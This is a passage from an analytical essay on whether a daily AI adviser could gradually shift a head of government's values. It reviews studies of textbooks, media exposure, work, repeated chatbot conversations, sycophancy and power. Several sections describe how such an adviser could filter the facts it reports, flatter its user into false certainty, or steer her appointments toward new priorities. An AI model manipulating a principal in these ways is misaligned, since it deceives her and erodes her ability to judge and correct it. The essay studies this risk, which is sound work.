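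The students seem to have meant what they said. If the books had merely taught them to sound agreeable, their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general might have risen, but it did not. In the sample as a whole, the new books were also associated with less investment in stocks and bonds.

The effects were still there one to four years after the students had finished school, and they were no weaker among those who had finished longest ago. This counts against the idea that a change lasts only while something supports it. Both sets of students had gone to the same university and lived under the same state media, so no obvious difference in their surroundings explains why their opinions stayed different. The effect of three years of new textbooks, which pupils had to learn for an exam that decided their futures, appears to have lasted without further support.

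The reform had less effect on the attitudes closest to values. The government wanted students to feel more Chinese and to put the environment ahead of growth. Neither their sense of national identity nor their views on ethnic minorities changed by a statistically significant amount, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if it changed at all. They did become more doubtful that ordinary people can judge their leaders, which is close to a political principle. But when Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 347 other students on paper a year later, they got quite a different result on that question.

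### When people keep the new source and when they drop it

Two experiments with news show more directly what happens after the influence stops, and they suggest that much depends on whether people want to keep listening.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave students in Beijing free software to bypass the Chinese government's internet censorship. The 18-month study included about 1,800 students. Nearly half of those who received only the software never switched it on. Of those who used it regularly, fewer than 5% often visited foreign news sites.

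The researchers gave another group the same software along with four months of encouragement. Newsletters about foreign news sites, sent during the first two months, had little effect. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. The quizzes increased the time students spent on the newspaper's site, and the effect lasted after the payments ended. Over the remaining 14 months, those who had switched the software on spent 4.4 minutes a week longer on the site than those who had received no encouragement, which adds up to less than five hours.

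By the end, the encouraged students knew more about censored events and were more pessimistic about China's economy. According to SCCEI's summary of the published results, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, they trusted the government 21% less than students without the software did and were 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad. Chen and Yang combined all their measures and found that the typical student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. About 23% paid to keep the software when the free subscription ran out.

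Fear of the authorities probably did not distort the answers much. At the start of the study, the researchers asked half the students directly whether they trusted the central government, and asked the other half using a method that hid individual answers. About 69% of the first group and about 70% of the second expressed distrust.

Chen and Yang did not test whether the students' values had changed. They recorded attitudes to risk, patience and generosity only at the start, since they did not expect these to change during the study. They did show that someone can come to see her country quite differently through a source she has learned to trust. The students' free access ended just before the last survey, so we can't tell what would have remained after a year without it.

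Inspired by this experiment, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested an older and more settled group. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, with an average age of 54. In late August and September 2020 they offered about 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, which leans liberal, and used quizzes to check that they did. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that these viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours a week for nearly four weeks, more than 20 hours in all.

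Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that afterwards the viewers were 7 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to support voting by mail, and 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that the viewers' warmth towards Donald Trump fell by 3 points, but that they found no effect on how people voted. Attitudes to policing, race and climate change barely changed, and few if any viewers switched party.

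Politeness seems an unlikely explanation here as well. The viewers were paid to watch CNN, so any who wanted to please the people paying them would have praised it. The viewers trusted Fox less afterward but liked CNN no better.

When the payments stopped, most participants went back to watching Fox. Two months later the effects had "largely receded", Broockman and Kalla wrote, as quoted in News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). Kalla was more cautious in the Yale magazine, calling the later data inconclusive, though he thought many of the effects had gone.

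The students in Beijing and the Fox viewers were both paid for a time to read or watch something new. The students valued their new source and kept using it after the payments ended, and their changed opinions lasted at least as long as they had access to it. The viewers never took to CNN. Age may explain part of the difference. The viewers also already had a channel they loved, while many of the students had never seen a foreign newspaper, and that may explain part of it too. On this evidence, a president who consults an AI every morning because she finds it useful is closer to the students, who kept reading without being paid, although she is probably nearer the viewers in age.

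### Work, which persuades nobody

Some of the best evidence on middle-aged and older adults comes from research on jobs, not persuasion. Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, sociologists at the US National Institute of Mental Health, interviewed working men in 1964 and some of them again in 1974 to learn whether a job changes the person who does it. They were especially interested in self-directed work, which is complex, varied and not closely supervised.

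In *Job Conditions and Personality*, Kohn and Schooler concluded that men who did such work became more flexible in their thinking and more self-directed in their outlook on themselves and society. Their measure of self-direction is broad and includes trusting other people and holding personal moral standards instead of just obeying rules, so it overlaps with the value that Schwartz calls self-direction. Self-directed men also moved over time into jobs that gave them more freedom, so the influence ran both ways. In their earlier paper, *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning*, Kohn and Schooler judged that complex work clearly affected the man more than he affected the work.

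They thought a job changes a man's values because it "confronts him with demands he must try to meet". Someone who solves problems for himself all day comes to see this as normal and good, and carries that attitude into the rest of his life. According to *Reflections on a 30-Year Career of Research on Work and Personality*, this also helps explain why middle-class American parents wanted their children to be self-directed, while working-class parents, whose jobs were more routine and more closely supervised, valued obedience and neatness.

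These men were past the impressionable age. Schooler, Mulatu and Oates interviewed them again in 1994 and 1995, 20 years after their second interview, and found that self-directed work still affected how they thought and how self-directed they were. *Work made us what we are* (Fujihara, Kikkawa and Schooler, 2018) found the same relationships among older men in the United States and Japan.

Nobody assigned the men their jobs at random, so the findings rest on statistical models meant to separate a job's effect from the reasons a man ended up in it, and those models need assumptions that nobody can fully check. The findings still help address the most serious gap in the evidence from Bennington and China, which is that the people studied were young. Adults' values also seem to stay open to influence from the conditions they work in for eight hours a day.

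An AI adviser could change these working conditions for a president without ever mentioning values. In her first year, she might read the court records and argue with her ministers before deciding whom to pardon. By her eighth, the AI might read the records and draft three options with a recommendation, and she would initial one. If Kohn and Schooler are right about ordinary jobs, she may come to care somewhat less about thinking for herself and be more content to follow a settled procedure. But the men in routine jobs had supervisors who could dismiss them, while she would still be in charge, and it isn't clear that a routine she chose herself would have the same effect.

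### What keeps a change in place

In these cases, years of exposure to particular people and institutions changed adults or near-adults, sometimes for decades. That supports the opponent's fifth premise, though more for attitudes than for core values. The longest-lasting changes, at Bennington and at work, usually came with new surroundings that kept supporting them. The converts to new religions described earlier also stayed for the company and the shared activities, and the Americans in panel studies who started going to church tended to continue. The Chinese textbooks, which were read by teenagers, are the clearest exception to this pattern.

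Even so, a sceptic could doubt that an AI could change a ruler's values, because it is one adviser and her social world is made up of many people whose respect she wants. Suppose the AI argues for liberty in the morning and the president spends the rest of the day with generals, party officials and a husband who all put order first. She is then like a Bennington student who went home to her parents every evening, and the students who stayed close to home tended not to change their views.

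An opponent would have to reply that an AI adviser can shape the rest of a ruler's day too. It could do this most easily through the information it gives her. Broockman and Kalla use the term "partisan coverage filtering" for reporting mainly the facts that suit one's own side. Fox gave little attention to Trump's failures in the pandemic, and CNN gave little attention to the agreements he helped broker between Israel and Arab states. Viewers of the two channels learned different facts, and according to Lempinen, the researchers think this coverage constantly renews viewers' loyalties. An AI that wrote every summary a president read could filter the facts in the same way for ten years, by design or by accident.

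The freedom to consult other sources protects a ruler only if she has some reason to use it, as the students who received the software show. They could have opened a newspaper, but almost none did until somebody encouraged them. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. The president would probably ask her AI where to look. The comparison isn't exact, because students don't have opposition parties criticizing them or an intelligence service that reports to them directly.

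Filtering alone would mainly give the president wrong or lopsided beliefs, making her an AI-misinformed ruler. The evidence from Bennington suggests that, for her values to change and stay changed, she would also need to be among people who respected her for the new ones. An AI that kept her diary and shortlisted candidates for her cabinet could bring some of these people to her, but it wouldn't need to bring them all. The Bennington women found their own husbands, and if the AI had moved the president a little towards liberty in her second year, she might herself choose an interior minister who cared about it. The minister would then support the change every day without the AI's help.

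The same process strengthens existing values at least as well as it changes them. A president who puts security first will tend to appoint people who agree with her, and they will reinforce that priority. Bennington students became liberal because they arrived among people who disagreed with their parents, and they had not chosen most of those people. A president chooses most of the people around her, and a sycophantic AI would help her choose people she likes. To surround her with people who held different values, an AI would have to recommend candidates who didn't appeal to her and repeatedly persuade her to appoint them. Others would also compete for access to her, as people did when kings had favourites, and an AI can arrange her meetings without controlling what the visitors say.

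Nobody has run an experiment in which an AI arranged a person's meetings or chose their colleagues for even a month, so any estimate of this effect's size is a guess. The effect seems more plausible for a ruler who has handed her schedule and appointments to the AI than for one who uses it to answer questions.

The source of the support also affects whether her new priorities would last if she stopped using the AI. If only the AI's briefings sustained them, losing the briefings might affect her as the end of the payments affected the Fox viewers, and she might put security first again within a few months. By the tests for a lasting change, the AI would not have reshaped her, although she would have governed as if it had for as long as she used it. If she had meanwhile filled her cabinet and her circle of friends with people who shared her new priorities, she could keep those priorities without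 the AI.

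## Whether small shifts add up

The opponent's sixth premise is that small shifts can add up to a large one if part of each shift lasts. A sceptic can accept that every conversation moves the president a little and still deny that ten years of them would move her far. The shifts may fade between conversations, later conversations may add less than earlier ones, and the advice may push her in opposite directions at different times. The two sides disagree most directly on this point, and researchers have barely begun to measure who is right.

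### Gandhi and the pills

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates the opponent's reasoning with a story. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he is a pacifist today and can foresee the deaths. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because with 99% of his reluctance he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives.

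Suppose Gandhi would be content, after careful thought, to take five of these pills and stop. When he decides whether to take a sixth, he has only 95% of his original pacifism, and by his new standards losing another 5% doesn't trouble him much. If he accepts each further 5% loss as easily, he ends up rampaging through Delhi, the outcome he rejected when a single pill would have caused it.

A president might likewise dismiss an adviser that told her in her first month to put liberty above security. But she might agree that a judge should review each detention after thirty days. A year later, having come to think a little better of judges, she might agree to fourteen days. Epistemic vigilance gives her little protection because she compares each proposal with what she believes at the time, not with what she believed when she took office.

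Alexander's story depends on the assumptions that the pills never wear off, that they all push the same way, and that the hundredth is as strong as the first. Changing the last assumption alone makes a large difference. A hundred pills leave no reluctance if each removes one percentage point of the original amount, but they leave about 37% if each removes 1% of what remains.

Gandhi also knows what the pill will do to him, but the president may not notice her values shifting, and she can't refuse a shift she doesn't notice. On the other hand, the pill works by definition, while she can hear an argument and remain unconvinced.

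If Gandhi sees that taking a fifth pill will make him want a sixth, he can treat the first pill as a decision about the whole series and refuse it. Alexander prefers a remedy that lets Gandhi keep some of the money. Before taking any pills, Gandhi could swear to stop at five and give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. It can be arbitrary, as long as people recognise it and commit to defending it before their values start to shift.

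A president could limit the effect of gradual changes in her values by listing, in her first month, the laws she would never sign, and giving the list to someone who would publish it if she signed one. The list would protect her conduct better than her values, since she could keep the promise after she had stopped caring about the reason for it. But to make the list, she would have to suspect from the start that she might change. Her old speeches and allies could later show her how her views had shifted, if she still consulted them.

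### One conversation a month

In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the AI's persuasion effect among the people questioned again was 12.9 points just after the conversation and 1.9 points about ten months later. These figures allow a rough calculation of the effect of repeated conversations. If a person had one such conversation every month, always on the same policy and with the AI always arguing for the same side, the result after a year would depend on how the effects combine.

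| How the conversations combine | Shift after a year | Shift in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Each one only restores the first shift | About 13 points | About 13 points |
| Each one leaves 1.9 points that never fade | About 23 points, plus what has yet to fade from recent conversations | Another 23 points every year, up to the end of the scale |
| The effects add fully, and the total fades by about 17% a month | About 67 points | About 74 points |

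The 17% in the last row is the constant monthly loss that would reduce 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months. The total stops growing at about 74 points because 17% of 74 is roughly 13, which is about what the next conversation adds.

Most people can't shift by 74 points on a 0–100 scale, since somebody who starts at 50 can move by at most 50. If the conversations were daily, the same rule would give about 2,000 points, so effects can't keep adding in full. The assumption that effects fade at a constant rate is also doubtful. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, about 60% of the effect had faded after one month. If effects fade that fast at first and more slowly afterwards, full addition gives roughly 40 to 50 points after a year.

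The middle row is also uncertain. Even if every conversation has as much lasting effect as the first, the margin of error around the 1.9 points means the lasting shift after a year could be anywhere from 5 to 40 points.

Which row is nearest the truth depends on how quickly persuasion saturates. If an AI uses its best arguments in the first conversation, and the people those arguments can move have already moved, the twelfth conversation will do little more than remind them. There are two hints that saturation happens within a single conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI that made about 12 checkable claims moved people by about 10 points, and one that made about 37 moved them by about 14. If the claims caused the shifts, the first 12 moved people more than twice as far as the next 25. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked opinions turn by turn in longer exchanges.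 The share of people who changed the strength or side of their position fell towards zero as the conversation went on, and from the 21st turn onwards most people changed neither.

A daily adviser's influence may level off more slowly, because new court rulings, bombings and budgets keep giving it new facts to argue from, and a president can't prepare replies to events that haven't happened yet. Nobody has measured how far persuasion can shift someone on a single question when the persuader has new material every week.

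How long a shift lasts may also depend on the kind of argument. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about free trade and a legal market in kidneys, and people reported their attitudes again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Most of the shifts remained after a week, but those produced by stories lasted longest. An adviser that moved a president less at first might therefore move her more over the years, if what it told her stayed with her.

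These figures all describe attitudes to policies, and nobody has comparable figures for core values. If values move less than attitudes and return more fully to where they started, every total in the table would be smaller, and the middle row's could be close to zero. If each conversation left a lasting shift of a tenth of a point, a 10-point shift would take more than eight years of monthly conversations. With daily conversations it would take just over three months, unless the effect saturated first.

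### What repeated conversations have done

A few studies have followed people through more than one conversation. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked to an AI four times, a week apart. Each person discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and kept the same subject and AI model throughout. After every conversation they rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

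*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' convictions were mostly stable. Those who began highly convinced rarely drifted far, and most movement was between neighbouring parts of the scale. Ratings of opinion change varied more, and many people rated the change above the midpoint. So a participant could say each week that the AI had influenced her while remaining as sure of her original arguments as before.

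This gives the sceptic some support, but the experiment was a poor test of whether small shifts add up. The AI had no position to defend. It had a hidden instruction to look for fallacies in the participant's first message, and the website offered participants ready-made ways to challenge its replies. The experiment had no comparison group without AI and no later follow-up. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who finished.

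Trust made the clearest difference between participants. Those who trusted AI models more reported larger changes of opinion, as did those who were more agreeable or outgoing. A president's trust in her AI adviser would presumably grow as it built a good record, so she might become as easily influenced as the more trusting participants even if she wasn't at first. But both trust and influence were self-reported, and some people may give high ratings to everything about AI. This evidence is too weak to support the paper's title, which says that only susceptible people can be persuaded.

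Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm, humorous and ready to talk about their own supposed experiences, and others cold and formal. Afterwards, people who had talked to the warm versions scored 4.9 points higher than the others on a measure of belief that AI is really conscious. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

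This is the best evidence so far that repeated conversations can do what a single one can't. It also suggests a limit, since twenty conversations that each left 0.9 points would have totaled about 18 if their effects had added fully. The comparison is rough, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups and the 0.9 may be noise. We also can't tell whether the effect built up over the month or whether frequent conversations just kept it from fading.

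Other results from the trial suggest that the effects level off early. People who talked to the warm versions shifted about 14 points toward seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, but the whole shift happened in the first week. The warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month. Letting the AI use earlier conversations made people feel that it remembered them, but had no effect on most of the outcomes that Kirk and colleagues measured. That is weak evidence against the opponent's expectation that a long shared history makes an adviser more influential, though a month of small talk gives an AI much less to work with than ten years of state papers would.

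Some reactions kept growing. With each week, people felt sadder when their conversations ended, and those who had talked to the AI all month were about twice as likely to stay and say goodbye to it as those who had talked to it once. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. A president could likewise come to like her AI adviser less and still find it hard to do without.

None of the studies here lasted longer than a month, and better evidence will be hard to get. AI companies could in principle follow their own users for years, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that these companies own a large share of the conversation records, which outside researchers mostly can't use. Even complete records would show only what people said to the AI, which is an imperfect guide to what they value.

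### Which way the advice leans

Shifts add up only if they point the same way. Suppose again that each monthly conversation leaves a lasting shift of 1.9 points, but with an equal chance of going in either direction. After a year, the typical distance from the starting point is then 1.9 × √12, or about 7 points, compared with 23 if every shift goes the same way. After ten years it is about 21 points, compared with 228, which is more than twice the length of the scale. The opponent therefore needs an adviser that leans the same way for years.

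A sycophantic adviser leans consistently, but towards whatever its user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe how this can make someone more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. Their sycophantic AI invents nothing, but it selects examples that would be typical if the user's theory were right, when it should select examples typical of the world as it is.

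Suppose the president thinks it 60% likely that emergency laws make the country safer. Every morning the AI picks out a true report that would be 1.5 times as likely to turn up if she were right as if she were wrong. If she treats ten such reports as a fair sample, without knowing what the AI left out, her confidence rises to almost 99%.

Conversation makes this worse, because the user's growing confidence gives a sycophantic AI more to agree with. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this loop and finds that even an imaginary user who weighs evidence perfectly by the rules of probability can become firmly convinced of something false. Neither restricting the chatbot to true statements nor warning the user that it might be sycophantic removed the danger. The paper compares the problem to the "yes-man effect", in which powerful people supposedly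 lose touch with reality because their subordinates agree with everything they say.

Real conversations sometimes look like this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against those ideas. But these logs come from people whose conversations had already gone badly wrong, so we can't tell how often an ordinary user or a president would start to spiral.

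Experiments with broader samples have found milder results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing money, giving to others and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from that leaning. Those who started on opposite sides finished 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

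People probably moved towards the middle because they learned something. Even a flattering reply can contain a point the person had overlooked, and on tasks with a right answer the AI made people more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be even more sycophantic, most of its arguments favoured the person's leaning and the pull towards the middle disappeared, but people still didn't become significantly more extreme than those who had no AI.

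So a sceptic can't rely on flattery to keep a president's values where they are. An AI can agree with her warmly and still lead her somewhere else. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found this in an experiment with 616 British adults, 452 of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The rest recorded their own views without talking to an AI. When the researchers told the AI to hold one of these positions, without telling it to persuade anyone, opinions moved towards that position. They moved further when the AI argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, and they moved in that direction even when it had no assigned position. The AI behaved sycophantically in nearly every conversation, but this wasn't associated with how much people's opinions changed. (An association would have been hard to detect, because there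 were so few conversations without sycophancy to compare.)

The opponent needs an unassigned lean of this kind, because it comes from the model's training, doesn't depend on the user's opinions, and would still be there the next day. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, three companies' systems also moved people's value priorities in much the same direction. But all these experiments measured the effect of one conversation, and a lean that shifts someone by a few points in the first conversation may shift them no further by the tenth.

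Three weeks of talking to a sycophantic AI didn't make people steadily more certain of their views either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. The people with the sycophantic AI felt no more certain than those with the neutral one, and their certainty stayed level or fell slightly. They were also no less humble about their opinions. A president's AI adviser could build on what it had already confirmed, but the AI in this study had no memory of earlier conversations.

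By the end, participants had become nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their conversations with other people, although they spent as much time with them. For a ruler, this might matter more than a rise in certainty. Friends and colleagues can tell her that she has changed, and an adviser that makes them seem less satisfying to talk to weakens that check without altering any of her opinions.

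Users may also help choose the direction. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the extra-sycophantic AI less than the ordinary one and found it less useful. People seem to like some flattery but tire of more, particularly when they need to make the right decision.

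Even if sycophancy does win over the years, the president's values may still change. She might start out putting security a little ahead of liberty, then spend ten years hearing from her adviser why she was right. She would still put security first, but by a wider margin. At first she would have accepted ninety days of detention without charge only after a series of bombings, and by the end she would accept it after a riot. A questionnaire that recorded only which value she put first would miss this change. This version of Gandhi's story also has the fewest natural stopping points, because each step takes her further in a direction she already approves of, and she has little reason to set a limit in that direction.

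The adviser will change over those ten years, which makes any steady lean harder to sustain. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and a president who used it that month would have had a different adviser a few weeks later. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more or less sycophancy. Accidental leans could therefore come and go as one model replaces another, unless developers keep training their models in similar ways. A deliberate lean could last longer, because whoever controlled the adviser could check that each new model still had it.

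## Whether rulers are easier or harder to change than other people

Most of the people who talked to persuasive AI in experiments were survey volunteers, and no head of government has taken part. The opponent's seventh premise is that power removes the checks that keep other people's values stable. A sceptic can reply that power also makes people stubborn. The evidence on both sides comes from experiments on people who briefly feel powerful, analyses of leaders' speeches, and historians' accounts of rulers whose aims changed in office.

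### Power and advice

People who feel powerful take less advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies that point this way. In one, 208 people about to start a business degree rated their own power at work, and their co-workers, four per person on average, rated how open they were to other people's opinions. Those who reported more power tended to be rated less open, but the link was weak. One standard deviation more power went with 0.12 standard deviations less openness.

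The other studies used guessing games. Participants estimated a quantity, saw somebody else's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 254 adults guessed how much money three jars of coins contained. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. When they saw another person's guesses, those who had written about having power moved 19% of the way toward them on average, compared with 28% for those who had written about lacking it and 26% for those who had written about meals. The other person's guesses were correct to the nearest dollar, so ignoring them made people less accurate. Those who felt powerful were more confident in their first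 guesses, though these were no better than anyone else's, and the extra confidence explained part of their reluctance to change them.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, reported much larger effects from a similar writing exercise. In one experiment, 199 students guessed people's weights from photographs and received advice from either an average earlier guesser or one of the best 5%. The table gives the share of judgments in which students ignored the advice completely.

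| Students had written about | Average adviser | Adviser in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Lacking power | 31.0% | 6.7% |

The students who felt powerful gave an expert's advice no more weight than an average guesser's. Tost and colleagues think that powerful people see an expert as a rival. In a further experiment, they asked 202 adults to write about having power and told half that they would later work with the adviser and half that they would compete against the adviser. Those expecting to compete ignored the expert in 38.7% of their judgments, compared with 15.1% for those expecting to cooperate.

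These figures are open to doubt because Francesca Gino collected the data for all four experiments, according to Many Co-Authors, a project in which her co-authors recorded who had collected the data for their joint papers. The researchers who write the blog Data Colada have presented evidence of data tampering in four other papers she co-wrote, all now retracted. Gino denies wrongdoing and has sued them. See and colleagues also found that power reduces advice-taking, so that finding doesn't depend on her data. But the finding about rivals and partners, which is more interesting here, does depend on it. If it is right, a president might take correction more easily from a machine than from a minister who wants her job.

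Both sets of experiments concern guesses about facts, and the participants only remembered having power. See and colleagues point out that people take factual advice to be accurate, but often adopt others' attitudes to be accepted. Rulers need acceptance less than most people do. In earlier work that See and colleagues describe, people who felt powerful were more willing to admit that a tedious task was tedious when others had praised it.

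Other results show how power could make persuasion easier. Pablo Briñol and colleagues found that people who felt powerful had more confidence in the thoughts behind their attitudes. If an adviser simply told a president to care more about liberty, her confidence in her existing views would make her resist. If it instead asked her why liberty had mattered to her as a student, she would come up with the reasons herself, and her power would make her surer of them. The value-change exercises in which participants wrote down their own reasons for helping others worked this way.

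### Age, conviction and experience

Rulers are also older than most participants in experiments. Visser and Krosnick, in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, found in three studies that people's attitudes change more easily in early and late adulthood than in middle age. A president of 75 would then be easier to persuade than one of 50, at least about policies. (Her core values are a different matter, since panel studies find that the values of older adults change less than those of the young.)

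Power may be part of the explanation. Eaton, Visser and colleagues found in *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (2009) that Americans are most likely to hold powerful social roles in midlife, that middle-aged people value being resolute highly, and that these roles account for part of their resistance to persuasion. A 75-year-old president still has the most powerful role in her country, so she may stay as hard to persuade as a middle-aged person until she retires.

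Politicians also seem to be selected for conviction. But politics rewards people who notice when voters' views change, and those who reach the top may simply be good at sounding convinced. Nobody has good evidence on which of these traits matters more.

Long experience of advisers is a more reliable defence, though it may fail with AI. A president has met generals who want aircraft, bankers who want lower taxes and ministers who want promotion, and she has learned to ask what each of them stands to gain. If she asks the same about an AI system, she may find no motive and feel reassured, even though its advice might serve the interests of the company that built it or the official who wrote its instructions.

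### Beliefs in leaders' speeches

Leaders seldom fill in questionnaires, so political scientists try to infer their beliefs from what they say in public. The best-known method is operational code analysis. Nathan Leites developed the idea in the early 1950s to describe how Soviet leaders thought about politics, and in 1969 Alexander George turned it into ten questions. Five concern the nature of politics, such as whether it is basically a matter of harmony or conflict, and five concern how to act in it, such as when to take risks.

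Software now does most of the analysis. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, applied the method to public speeches by George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. The program picks out verbs and records whether the speaker's side or somebody else is acting. It then places each action on a scale from punishing, threatening and opposing to supporting, promising and rewarding. To score how friendly a leader thinks the political world is, it subtracts the hostile share of other people's actions from the cooperative share. A score of 0.5 means that three-quarters of those actions were cooperative.

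Akan and Johnna Malici used the method on Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung, the leaders of Cuba and North Korea. When the Soviet Union collapsed, both men lost their main ally and the leading example of the system they had built. The Malicis found little sign that either changed his basic political beliefs. Castro and Kim had each been in power for more than thirty years, and hardly anyone around them could safely have told them they were wrong.

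Renshon (2008), in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems*, compared George W. Bush's foreign policy speeches from four periods and found more change in his beliefs. Yamashiro (2017), in *Religious Influences on Crisis Presidential Decision-Making*, reproduced the scores. Three of them appear below, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Period | How friendly the political world is | Optimism about reaching his goals | How cooperative his own strategy is |
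|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 to January 2001, before taking office | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| January to 10 September 2001 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Six months from 11 September 2001 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| January to July 2007 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Bush saw the world as friendlier when he took office and as much less friendly after the terrorist attacks of 11 September. About 76% of the actions he attributed to others were cooperative in the months before the attacks, and about 60% in the months after. Renshon found no significant change between that period and 2007, so by these measures the attacks changed Bush's outlook more than the next five years of briefings did.

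These are beliefs about how politics works, not core values. After an attack, a president may see the world as more hostile without wanting safety any more than before. Yamashiro's experiment suggests that the method leaves out a lot. He deleted all the religious language from Bush's speeches and scored them again, and none of the differences in the months after the attacks was statistically significant. Yamashiro still sees signs of religious influence in the small shifts that remained. A simpler reading is that a program that counts verbs can't detect a commitment as important to Bush as his faith.

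Speechwriters also shape speeches, so a change in a leader's score may reflect a change of speechwriter. If an AI system drafted a president's speeches, operational code analysis could show a shift in her beliefs when only the drafts had changed.

### Isolation and flattery

Power may help a ruler resist arguments, but it also affects what she hears. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier expects a government employee who sees the boss shredding documents to keep quiet, for fear of losing their job or, in some countries, their life. The people best placed to correct a ruler are therefore often those with the most to lose by speaking. Economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma" is that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they really think.

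Flattery makes the problem worse. Political scientist Xavier Márquez describes "flattery inflation", which Mercier discusses in *Not Born Yesterday*. Suppose a minister calls the president prudent, and she rewards him. Other ministers then call her prudent too, so the word no longer shows special loyalty. An ambitious minister has to call her the most prudent leader in the nation's history, and within a year anyone who merely calls her prudent sounds like a critic. The praise can escalate even if nobody believes it, because the ministers are competing with each other. On Mercier's account, absurd praise can even help the flatterer, because it shows that he doesn't mind losing everyone else's respect.

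Rulers often know that courtiers flatter them, and epistemic vigilance should lead them to discount the praise. But discounting praise doesn't reveal the criticism that people have withheld. A president who distrusts everyone at court is likely to welcome any adviser who seems to be outside the competition for influence. A ruler who expects her ministers to plot against her will also prefer advisers who could never take her place. European kings often trusted foreigners and commoners, who had no following of their own and depended entirely on royal favour. A frightened ruler may be drawn to an AI adviser mainly because it can't seize the presidency for itself.

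However, AI companies may compete to please the ruler, as ministers do. If several want a government's business, the one whose system pleases the ruler most has an advantage, so the others have a reason to make theirs more agreeable. Their systems would then become more and more flattering, although buyers who need accurate forecasts would push companies the other way.

These pressures are strongest in dictatorships. The president in the earlier examples faces newspapers, courts and an opposition that will tell her she is wrong without being asked. She can avoid listening to them, but she can't easily avoid knowing that they disagree. The seventh premise is therefore much more plausible for a ruler like Kim Il Sung than for an elected head of government who expects to face the voters.

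### Gorbachev's change of aims

Mikhail Gorbachev is probably the clearest modern case of a powerful ruler whose aims changed in office. He became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985, at 54, and began with conventional measures, such as investment in heavy machinery, stricter discipline at work and a campaign against alcohol. In 1989 he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending troops. In 1990 he gave up the Communist Party's constitutional monopoly on power.

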